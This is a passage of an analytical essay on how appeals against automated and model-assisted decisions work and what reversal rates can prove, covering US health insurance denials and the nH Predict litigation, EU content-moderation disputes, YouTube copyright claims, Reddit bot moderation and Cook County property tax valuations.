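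KFF calculated the two Medicare Advantage rates differently, so the sharp difference between the rows is not directly comparable as a one-year change. For 2024 it pooled all requests, while for 2025 it weighted insurers' rates by enrolment, which gives more influence to insurers such as UnitedHealth that require few authorisations per member but deny a larger share of requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Humana received 2.2 and denied 5.8%, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for treatments it nearly always approves, its denial rate will rise even if it denies no more requests than before.

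### Why half of all denials need not be wrong

*Half of Denials Get Reversed*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article about Bloomberg's findings, concludes that the care insurers avoid paying for is medically necessary in at least half of cases. That would follow only if people who accept a denial had cases as strong as those of people who appeal, but people with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal.

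The overturn rate is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reversed 93 of those in full or in part. If all 885 uncontested denials were correct, about 9% of denials were wrong. If the uncontested denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was about 81%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, but the appeals data can't narrow the range. For 2025, even the lower figure is unavailable because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have had no appeals.

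An insurer that denies an incomplete request and reverses the denial once the records arrive may have applied its rules correctly both times. The patient has still waited for care she was entitled to, and a clearer form might have spared her the delay. At Duly Health and Care, a large medical practice in Illinois, about 60% of overturned denials had an administrative cause, such as missing records or confusion over what the insurer wanted, its chief revenue officer told Bloomberg. The rest involved clinical discussions. One practice's experience can't show how common administrative reversals are nationally.

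Reviewers' habits and incentives also differ between markets. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. According to KFF, government inspectors have suggested that this encourages plans to look harder at appeals in the first place, which may help explain why more of them succeed in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or Marketplace plans. Shavell's theory would predict this difference, but the three markets also serve different patients, so the comparison can't confirm the theory.

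Insurers within the same market differ just as much. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. In Medicaid, UnitedHealth reversed 81% and CVS 22%. Centene may refuse too readily at first, ask for documents in a confusing way, or be more generous on appeal. CMS does not require insurers to give the reasons for their appeal decisions or to break the results down by treatment, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

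Traditional Medicare's 2022 figures by type of service suggest that patients and suppliers selected strong cases to appeal for some services but not for others. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for equipment such as power wheelchairs and artificial limbs, and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for regular ambulance trips and won 26.3%. It looks as though they appealed over equipment only when they had a strong case. But they also appealed just 6.6% of denials for certain hospital outpatient services and won only 22.2% of those appeals, so a low appeal rate doesn't guarantee that only strong cases are appealed.

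### Patients, doctors and hospitals

Patients, doctors and hospitals can all ask an insurer to reconsider a denial, but they differ in their reasons for appealing and their ability to do it. A patient may have her health at stake, but she is often ill and new to appeals. Her doctor knows the medicine and can supply the records, but has to find the time. A hospital that has already treated her wants to be paid and, as a repeat player like the insurer, can spread the cost of an appeals department over thousands of claims.

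Patients and their doctors can have different interests. When an insurer refuses a doctor's request, the doctor may find it quicker to prescribe something else than to contest the refusal, and the substitute could be a sensible compromise or a worse treatment. The federal figures do not separate appeals by patients from those by doctors or hospitals, so they do not show how often each group wins.

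Handling prior authorisations is expensive even for large medical practices. The Iowa Clinic, which has more than 250 doctors and other clinicians, employs about 30 people to do it, according to the Los Angeles Times. A patient acting alone has to learn the procedure from scratch.

Many patients don't know they can appeal. Axios' *ACA insurers deny 20% of claims* (2025) quotes Chris Bond, a spokesman for the insurers' trade association AHIP, who defended the industry's denials by saying that "an appeal is always available", with both internal and external review. But in a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people with Medicare, 45% among people with Medicaid and 34% among Marketplace customers. One in ten people who had a problem with their insurance in the previous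 year had filed a formal appeal.

ProPublica's *Delayed Cancer Treatment. Missed Medication* reports that customers of Ambetter, Centene's Marketplace brand, gave similar reasons for not appealing. Some had not known their rights, and others had not known how to appeal. People contested only 7% of Ambetter's prior authorisation denials in 2025, and more than half of those appeals succeeded. A few customers got their care after complaining to a politician or a state agency, which gives people who know whom to contact an extra route to review.

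Unlike the players in the Essex school experiment, patients who appeal can face a financial risk. A patient who stays in a nursing home while appealing her insurer's decision to stop paying may owe the cost of the extra days if she loses. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that this discourages people from asking for a review. One patient whose insurer cut off his nursing home coverage after 20 days appealed and lost. He moved to an assisted living facility, where he paid an average of $7,000 a month for the ten months until he died, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023).

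It is hard to tell whether poorer, less educated or sicker patients appeal less often, because insurers report totals and not the characteristics of the people they refuse. In the survey, Medicaid patients, who have low incomes, were more likely than Marketplace customers to know about external appeals, so awareness doesn't simply rise with income. Sicker patients could appeal more often because the treatment is more valuable to them, or less often because the paperwork is harder. It is reasonable to suspect that the burden of appealing keeps some of the most vulnerable patients from doing so, but the federal data can't show how many.

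### What an insurer gains when few people appeal

If a Medicare Advantage insurer wrongly refused to cover a $1,000 treatment, and the patient were as likely to appeal and win as the average person whose request was denied in 2024, the insurer would expect to pay only about $93. This overstates the financial incentive to deny care, since patients with good cases probably appeal more often than others. Untreated patients can also become sicker and cost more later, as the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver told Bloomberg, though by then they may have switched to another insurer.

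The appeal figures alone can't show that an insurer refuses claims expecting that few people will object. That accusation is central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, as summarised by ThinkAdvisor, the program predicts a discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients.

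Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of medical professionals to deny care, knowing that the program had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. A *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, which used the same program, contains the same 0.2% figure.

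The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, as Healthcare Dive explains, so it is not the error rate for all denials. The 0.2% seems to come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers claims in Marketplace plans. The patients who are suing had Medicare Advantage plans, where people appealed 7.5% of prior authorisation denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Those figures are averages over every kind of treatment, and the rate for nursing home stays could be lower. Even so, UnitedHealth would have been wrong to expect 99.8% of Medicare Advantage patients not to appeal.

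UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum says that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. But the health news site STAT reported in an investigation that managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If that is accurate, a human could have made every decision and still had little freedom to depart from the prediction.

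The court has ruled on procedure but has not yet decided who is right. A federal judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the source code or the underlying data (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

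Her order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the program and naviHealth, the company that runs it. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth could have changed other things at the same time. The order requires UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017, partly so the patients can find out what else changed.

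UnitedHealth has also reserved the argument that the patients did not complete the appeals the law requires before a lawsuit, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025). If courts accept that argument, patients who are too ill or discouraged to appeal could also lose their right to sue, and the insurer would be most protected from lawsuits over denials that patients had not appealed.

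The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised a review by clinicians and did not get it. This argument would let them claim damages without proving that each denial was wrong. UnitedHealth wants to respond that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and it filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

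### AI-drafted appeals

Patients and hospitals now use AI to write appeals, which reduces the effort that keeps many of them from trying. Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer, needed a liver transplant that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas had refused several times. She won approval with the help of Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, and had the transplant in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The insurer did not answer questions about her case. Nobody knows whether a letter written without AI would also have worked.

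Hospitals have more to gain from speed because they file so many appeals. Aspirion, which sells AI for this purpose, says its system produces first appeals 2.2 times faster and raises overturn rates by more than 20%, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review. No independent researcher appears to have checked these figures. Aspirion does not say whether the 20% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If its clients won 50% of appeals before, the new rate could be 60% or 70%. It also does not say whether the AI handled the same mix of cases as the staff had. According to the same article, only 14% of hospitals and other providers use AI to manage denials.

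Public data show no large increase in appeals through 2024. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage was 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, and in Marketplace plans it was still only about 0.3% of denied claims in 2024. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts that people will pursue small disputes they used to drop, but this has yet to appear in the insurance figures. Current reporting could easily miss it, because most of the growth in AI-drafted appeals may have come after 2024, and the prior authorisation reports for 2025 leave out the number of appeals.

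Insurers are responding partly by requiring fewer approvals, which leaves fewer patients needing to appeal. UnitedHealth says it is cutting the number of authorisations it requires by 30%, and AHIP says its members have dropped the requirement for 11% of medical services, which amounts to 6.5 million fewer requests. Jim Bohnsack, an executive at Aspirion, which profits from concern about denials after treatment, thinks insurers have instead moved their scrutiny to that stage, when they use language models to search medical records for reasons not to pay. Becker's Hospital Review cites industry figures in which prior authorisation denials fell by 7.7% in 2024 while denials for lack of medical necessity rose by 5%. Such a shift would mean that fewer patients go without treatment but more hospitals have to fight for payment afterwards.

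AI may do more good before a denial than after it. If administrative problems cause most reversible denials, as they did at Duly, software that checks a request before the doctor sends it could prevent many of these denials at little cost. In a trial with a national insurer in which no human on either side handled the requests, Ensemble says 92% succeeded, but the trial covered only radiology.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

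Several states now require a clinician to make the decision to deny care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI to help assess requests, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups of patients.

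Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which addresses the risk that a doctor will approve whatever the software suggests. This limit will be hard to enforce without records of how long directors spend on each file and how often they disagree with the recommendation.

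These laws leave out many patients. State insurance law does not generally reach employers that fund their own health plans, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage. California's rule against relying solely on group data would therefore not have protected the UnitedHealth patients, even though they complain of almost exactly that practice. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review Medicare Advantage denials made on medical grounds, but the dispute over nH Predict arose anyway. The state laws also do not cover purely administrative denials, the kind that software is most likely to issue alone.

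A clinician's review also does little to help patients if she lacks the relevant expertise. Richie Jones needed further treatment after surgery for prostate cancer, but Ambetter refused to cover the proton therapy his oncologist recommended. The oncologist appealed and lost. Another oncologist had advised Ambetter on the first decision, but an obstetrician-gynaecologist advised it on the appeal, ProPublica reports. In an American Medical Association survey, only 16% of physicians who had discussed a denial with an insurer's doctor said that this doctor was often or always qualified, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers*. The association represents the doctors whose requests insurers refuse, so the true share may be higher.

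Both state laws also let insurers use software to choose which requests a clinician examines. Sutter wants insurers to publish separate approval, denial and overturn rates for the requests that software sends to a clinician and those it does not. An insurer could go further and have clinicians judge a random sample of requests without knowing which ones the software had flagged. If the clinicians denied unflagged requests nearly as often as flagged ones, the software's selection of who risks a denial would have little to do with medicine.

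## Appeals against content moderation

EU law lets people on both sides of a decision about a social media post ask for a review. If software removes a harmless post, the person who wrote it can appeal, and if the software leaves up a post that breaks the rules, the person who reported it can appeal. Insurance appeals differ because nobody with a right of appeal has a reason to complain when an insurer wrongly pays for a treatment.

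### Who has a stake in a post

If a man in Slovakia posts a slur about his Roma neighbours and a local charity reports it, he wants the post to stay up and the charity wants it removed. If he had used someone else's song in a video, the rights holder would also have a stake, and might prefer to leave the video up and collect the advertising money. The platform has to satisfy users, advertisers and regulators without spending much on each post.

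*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions from eight large platforms and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority automatically. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The company had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

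At this scale, even a small error rate leaves many people with a grievance. TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. If the other 2.4% were wrong, and the same rate held for the 2026 removals, TikTok's software would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months. Some of the people affected would not know that they had a good case. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises research finding that users often first learn of a rule when a platform punishes them for breaking it.

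### The route under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has covered online platforms since February 2024, though it exempts small firms from most of the duties below. Under Article 20, a platform must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. They can challenge decisions to remove a post, suspend an account or take no action on a report. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Software may still sort the complaints and recommend an answer, so the article does not guarantee that a person will examine each one closely.

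Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform bears most of the cost even when it wins. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.

Under Article 23, if someone frequently sends reports or complaints that are manifestly unfounded, the platform must warn her and then stop processing them for a reasonable period. It has to consider how many she has sent, what share were groundless, how serious the abuse was and what she intended. This is gentler than the cap in baseball, where any failed challenge counts against the team. Losing an arguable appeal doesn't reduce the number a user can file later, so she doesn't need to save her complaints for the most important posts.

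Users also need a usable complaint form to exercise their right to complain. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not give users a compliant way to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### How often platforms change their minds

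In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). As with insurers, people choose which decisions to appeal, so 30% is not necessarily the share of all decisions that were wrong. The total also combines platforms with very different rules and counts a suspended account the same as a deleted comment.

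There is less information about people whose reports a platform refuses. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares eight platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. Users in the EU reported more than 400,000 items a month to these platforms as illegal. For every 100 items reported, Facebook took 9 actions, Instagram 19, YouTube 53 and X 64. Facebook's low figure could mean that its users send poor reports or that it ignores good ones.

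Reports from trusted flaggers, organisations that regulators have approved for their expertise, help a little to separate these explanations. Facebook took 3 actions per 100 items that trusted flaggers reported, compared with 62 at TikTok and 96 at Pinterest. Approved experts are unlikely to have been wrong about 97% of what they sent to Facebook. But the Danish centre found the platforms' figures unclear and hard to compare, so the gap may partly reflect how each company counts.

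People whose reports fail can appeal, but their appeals may rarely succeed. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 such appeals for the first half of 2025. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved none, rejected 2 and classed 159 as invalid. Tumblr is small, and larger platforms may treat these appeals differently.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes submitted to the Centre, one of the outside bodies, between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre is based in Dublin and takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It considers whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and had decided 10,285 by the end of March.

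| What the user contested | Decisions | Decided by default | Judged on the content | Overturned, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 1,800 | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | Over 3,200 | About a third | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Not reported | Nearly all | Under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 72% | 2,907 | 59% |

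The Appeals Centre issues a default decision in the user's favour, without judging the case, when the platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. If the post is still online, staff can often follow the user's link instead, but they can't do this with a deleted post or a suspended account. This helps explain why defaults are less common in the second row.

Users won 88% of all decisions if defaults are counted, but that figure mostly reflects how often platforms failed to send anything. Even the 59% is hard to interpret, because users chose what to dispute and platforms then, in effect, chose which files to supply. A company that sent only the files for cases it expected to win would lower the overturn rate without moderating any better.

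Appeals Centre Europe had begun issuing default decisions by the time of its first *Transparency Report* (2025). Figures from that report, given by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, imply that about half of the centre's first 1,500 or so decisions were defaults. The later rise to 72% may reflect a change in the mix of cases rather than less cooperation from platforms. The centre started taking suspension cases in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category.

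Platforms and the Appeals Centre disagree about who is to blame when the centre doesn't receive disputed content. The centre says companies sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has started to send content.

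A user who wins a dispute may still not get her account back. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report the 2025 results of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In disputes over restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor. Across all its cases, 69% of people complaining about TikTok eventually got what they wanted, either because the platform backed down early or because it followed the decision. For Meta's platforms, the figure was below 7%. Eder, Russo and their colleagues all work for either User Rights or Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, and both employers stand to gain if platforms take these disputes more seriously. The large difference between companies is still informative because the same body handled both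 sets of complaints.

In Shavell's model, the threat of an appeal gives the first decider a reason to decide correctly, because the reviewer would correct a wrong decision. That threat is much weaker for a platform that can ignore the reviewer. The platform usually still pays the fee and must publish the share of decisions it carries out, which regulators can see. It might reasonably prefer this to finding thousands of old posts and defending each suspension. The user would then have waited an average of 65 days for an Appeals Centre decision that the platform does not carry out.

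### Organisations that appeal in bulk

Organisations bring many of the Appeals Centre's cases about posts that platforms left up, often to document a pattern as well as to get particular posts removed. Three groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 such cases that the centre judged on the content. They won 68% of their cases. Without them, the overturn rate for these disputes would have been about 58%, not 63%.

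Like the hospitals that appeal against insurers, these groups are repeat players that learn which posts break which policy. Individuals who complain only once have less chance to learn from earlier decisions. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases. But the groups did not get many posts removed. The Appeals Centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which a platform followed its decision.

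The Appeals Centre overturned 45% of the hate speech removals it judged (35 of 77) and 70% of the refusals to remove (1,006 of 1,433). This difference is not reliable evidence that platforms are too lenient, because practised campaigners brought many of the appeals against refusals, while appeals against removals probably came mostly from people defending their own words. The two rates would differ even if a platform made both errors equally often. Comparing the errors would require checking random samples of removed posts and of reported posts that stayed up.

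### Reports as a weapon

A report takes a few seconds to send and can silence a rival or critic even if their post breaks no rule, so it may seem worth sending even when it is unlikely to succeed. If a platform counts reports without reading them, several people acting together can make success more likely.

Some communities on Reddit, a discussion site, have automatically removed comments that received a set number of reports. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons that moderators and bots gave for their decisions, and one was that a comment had received ten or more reports. Under such a rule, ten people who dislike an opinion can have it removed until a human moderator restores it. Raising the threshold to 50 would make this harder, but it would also leave real abuse online for longer if only 20 people reported it.

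Article 23 offers limited protection because it targets people who frequently send groundless reports. If each of the ten sends a single report, none of them looks like an abuser. The platform would need to notice that the same accounts keep acting together. The poster can get her comment back by appealing, but by then the discussion may have moved on.

The rate of false reporting is unclear. Facebook took no action on 91 of every 100 reported items, but those reports may include malicious ones, honest mistakes and valid reports that Facebook should have acted on. A platform can also abuse this uncertainty by dismissing inconvenient reports as a coordinated campaign.

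Posters can also appeal strategically. A spammer loses little by appealing every removal, and if reviewers are in a hurry, a few of his posts may be restored. Article 23 should work better here, because one account that files hundreds of hopeless complaints is easy to spot. Spammers who can open a new account for each complaint will still get around it.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system gives rights holders a much larger role than ordinary reporting does. Qualifying rights holders supply copies of their songs or films, and the software compares new videos with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the rights holder's behalf and applies the policy the holder has chosen, which may be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track who watches it.

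Suppose a pianist uploads her own performance of a Bach prelude to YouTube, and YouTube's software mistakes it for a record label's recording. She can dispute the claim, but the dispute goes to the label, not to YouTube. The label has 30 days to release or uphold the claim, which expires if the label does not reply. If she disputes the claim promptly, YouTube holds the advertising revenue in the meantime.

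If the label upholds its claim, she can appeal, and the appeal also goes to the label. The label then has seven days to release the claim, let it lapse or send YouTube a formal copyright request to take the video down. (When a claim blocks a video, the uploader can skip the first stage and appeal immediately.) If YouTube accepts the request, it removes the video and puts a copyright strike on her channel. If she gets three strikes within 90 days, she can lose the channel.

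She can answer with a counter-notification, a legal statement that the removal was a mistake. YouTube then restores the video unless the label shows within ten working days that it has gone to court. YouTube checks whether the legal notices meet its requirements, but it does not decide who owns the music. The label, which has a financial interest in the claim, has therefore judged it twice before she can force the dispute towards a court.

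Appealing therefore puts the pianist's channel at risk. Suppose the video would earn her $200 and she is 90% sure that the label would withdraw its claim, so her expected gain from appealing is $180. If her channel is worth $20,000 to her, and she believes that appealing raises the risk of losing it by just one percentage point, her expected loss is $200. She does better not to appeal, even though she is almost certainly right.

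In its copyright report for the first half of 2021, YouTube counted about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million. These figures are five years old, and YouTube's system has grown since. Uploaders may have won some disputes because the claimant never replied, which would make those wins a little like the Appeals Centre's defaults. Most people who did not dispute a claim had probably used someone else's music, but the figures don't show how many were in the pianist's position.

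Dishonest claimants can exploit the same reluctance. Two men in Arizona pleaded guilty in a scheme that collected more than $20 million in YouTube royalties on music they did not own. The scheme could continue only while the real owners did not notice it or could not stop it. One outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, cannot help musicians in that position because it does not take copyright disputes.

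### When Reddit's moderators overrule its bots

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit with the help of bots, which are often simple filters that remove comments containing certain words. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a case as disputed if two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

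In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. In 93% of those, the bot had removed content that a human then approved. Alipour and colleagues conclude that the bots remove too much and that people correct them.

The conclusion is plausible, but the logs were much better suited to finding comments that bots wrongly removed than comments they wrongly left up. A bot usually records no action when it leaves a comment up, so if a human later removes the comment, the logs don't record a dispute. The 87% is a share of disputes, not of the bots' decisions, so a bot could be right 99 times out of 100 and still start most of the disputes if it acts often enough.

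Another of the paper's figures is hard to reconcile with the 87%. Cases involving only human moderators accounted for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, but only 8% of disputed sequences began and ended with a human. Both figures can be true only if the purely human disputes were far longer than the rest. The direction of the finding seems reliable, since bot removals followed by human approvals dominate the sequences, but the exact percentage deserves some caution.

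The sample is also unusual because the subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most of them dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, where a banned word may well appear in a legitimate argument. Alipour and colleagues do not claim that these subreddits represent Reddit as a whole. The data end in November 2022, so they cover older and cruder tools than many platforms use now. The logs record what moderators did but not whether the poster had asked for a review. Some of these corrections probably began with a complaint and others with a moderator's routine check.

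### What a count of reversals can prove

Reversals are a poor basis for estimating how often a system is wrong, but they can sometimes prove that it was wrong more often than the company promised. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, set out the argument. All three work at Meta. Suppose a platform makes *D* removals, of which *F* are wrong by its own rules, and later reverses *R* of them on appeal. If it reverses only wrongful removals, then

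*R* ≤ *F*

*R* is a lower bound on *F* no matter who appeals, but the bound is weak when few wrongly treated users do. If only one in ten complains, *R* will be far below *F*.

Real reviewers also restore some posts that the platform had been right to remove. If *ε* is the share of reversals that are mistaken in this way, the number of wrongful removals is at least (1 − *ε*) × *R*. The platform has missed its target if

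(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

where *b* is its error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals that it promised to allow.

In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them, and has a budget of 3% for wrongful removals, or 30,000. If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Even if a fifth of the reversals were mistaken, at least 37,600 removals, or 3.76%, were wrong. To argue that it stayed within budget, the platform would have to claim that at least 17,000 of its reversals, or 36.2%, were mistaken.

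The platform also does not have to wait for every appeal to arrive. Once it has reversed more than 30,000 removals, it has exceeded the budget (assuming no mistaken reversals), and later appeals can only add to the count. In the illustration, this happens after about 64% of the eventual reversals. A worse system with 150,000 eventual reversals would reach that point after 20% of them.

The allowance for mistaken reversals may need to be large. In the earlier worked example where everyone who was refused appealed, it would have to be 31%.

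Several other conditions have to hold. Each reversal must apply to one of the removals in the count, and the platform must count it only once. A company that divides this month's reversals by this month's removals breaks the first condition, because some of the reversals concern earlier removals. The reviewer must also apply the same rules to the same evidence as the software did. If a user wins by explaining that her post quoted a film, the reviewer has new information, so the reversal doesn't show that the software's decision was wrong on the original evidence. Many health insurance reversals would fail this condition too, because the doctor sends missing records with the appeal. Finally, the platform must have set its target in advance for that particular set of removals.

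"Wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own standard. If the software and the reviewers misread a policy the same way, the reviewers will uphold the bad removals and *R* will stay low. A platform can also keep *R* low by granting fewer appeals. A count below the budget is therefore no evidence that moderation is good. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, for instance, reversals can't exceed a 3% budget, however many removals are wrong.

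A similar argument works for posts that a platform wrongly leaves up. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and admits, after users' reports, that it missed 140,000 others. Even if every removal was right, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%, so it broke its promise if it had promised to catch 95%. The million must include removals of such posts by every route, since leaving some out would understate the share the platform caught.

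Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing reversals with an audit of randomly chosen removals tests the audit, not the moderation. If a sound audit finds that at most 6% of removals were wrong, reversals will hardly ever exceed 6%, however bad the platform is, because an audit of a worse platform would find a higher share of wrong removals. If reversals do exceed the audit's upper limit, one of the two counts is probably faulty or they cover different sets of removals.

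The paper reports no data, and its 47,000 reversals are hypothetical. Nobody has yet shown that a real platform's reversals exceed a real target. The Commission's total of almost 50 million reversals suggests that the counts are large enough to be useful, but it combines many companies and kinds of content, so it can't be used to test any one target.

EU law also gives outsiders little to test, because platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation was but don't have to commit to a level of accuracy in advance or use a set method to calculate it. A company could define accuracy as the share of removals that were not reversed on appeal. If TikTok calculated its 97.6% that way, comparing the figure with the number of successful appeals would be circular, and TikTok could raise it by rejecting more appeals.

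## Appeals against model-based property valuations

When a house sells, anyone can compare the price with the tax assessor's valuation. Researchers can therefore estimate how often the assessor was wrong, even for homes whose owners never appealed. Records from insurers and platforms rarely allow this kind of estimate. Sale prices are an imperfect check, since a buyer may overpay and most homes don't sell in any given year.

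Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began valuing homes with a new machine-learning model in 2021. According to Liu, the model uses recent sales to estimate how prices vary with a home's size, age and location, and with factors such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to transit. The assessor's staff make some documented adjustments, check values by hand and mail each owner their home's value. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the value usually stays in place for three years unless the owner gets it reduced.

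### How one owner's reduction raises another's bill

In Illinois, city councils and school districts set their budgets before the assessor values any property, as The Real Deal's *Commercial property tax appeals cost Cook County homeowners $2B* (2025) explains. Owners then share the total in proportion to their assessed values. Leaving out exemptions, each owner's bill is

*L* × *A* / *T*

where *L* is the amount to be raised, *A* is the assessed value of her property and *T* is the assessed value of all property in the district.

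When a village must raise a fixed amount of property tax, one owner's successful appeal increases her neighbours' bills, whether or not the appeal was justified. Suppose the village must raise $60,000 from ten houses, each worth $300,000, so each owner should pay $6,000. If the model values one house at $400,000, its owner pays $7,742 and her nine neighbours pay $5,806 each. A successful appeal returns everyone to $6,000, which adds $194 to each neighbour's bill. But if the model had valued her house correctly and a reviewer wrongly cut the value to $200,000, she would pay $4,138 and each neighbour's bill would rise from $6,000 to $6,207.

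An owner can also pay too much when her valuation is exactly right. If the other nine owners each win a 10% reduction, her bill rises to $6,593, and her own file contains no mistake for her to cite. The cost of a tax reduction automatically shifts to everyone else in the district, unlike the cost of a wrongly paid insurance claim.

### What appeals add to the racial gap

*The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) compared assessed values with sale prices for 6.9 million American homes, using mortgage records to identify the owners' race. Among homes under the same local governments and tax rates, assessed values relative to sale prices were 12.7% higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners together. This costs the median minority homeowner about $300 to $390 a year.

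Just over half of the gap arose between neighbourhoods, because assessors' valuations responded less to local conditions than market prices did. But a gap of 5% to 6% remained within census block groups, which are areas of 600 to 3,000 people. Assessors seldom know an owner's race, so Avenancio-León and Howard looked at whether owners' responses to their valuations could explain the remaining gap. They found no national records of appeals, so they used the Cook County Assessor's records from 2002 to 2015 and compared owners in the same block group and year.

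| Stage | Average for all owners | Black owners, compared with white neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 percentage points lower |
| Won, if they appealed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction, if they won | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

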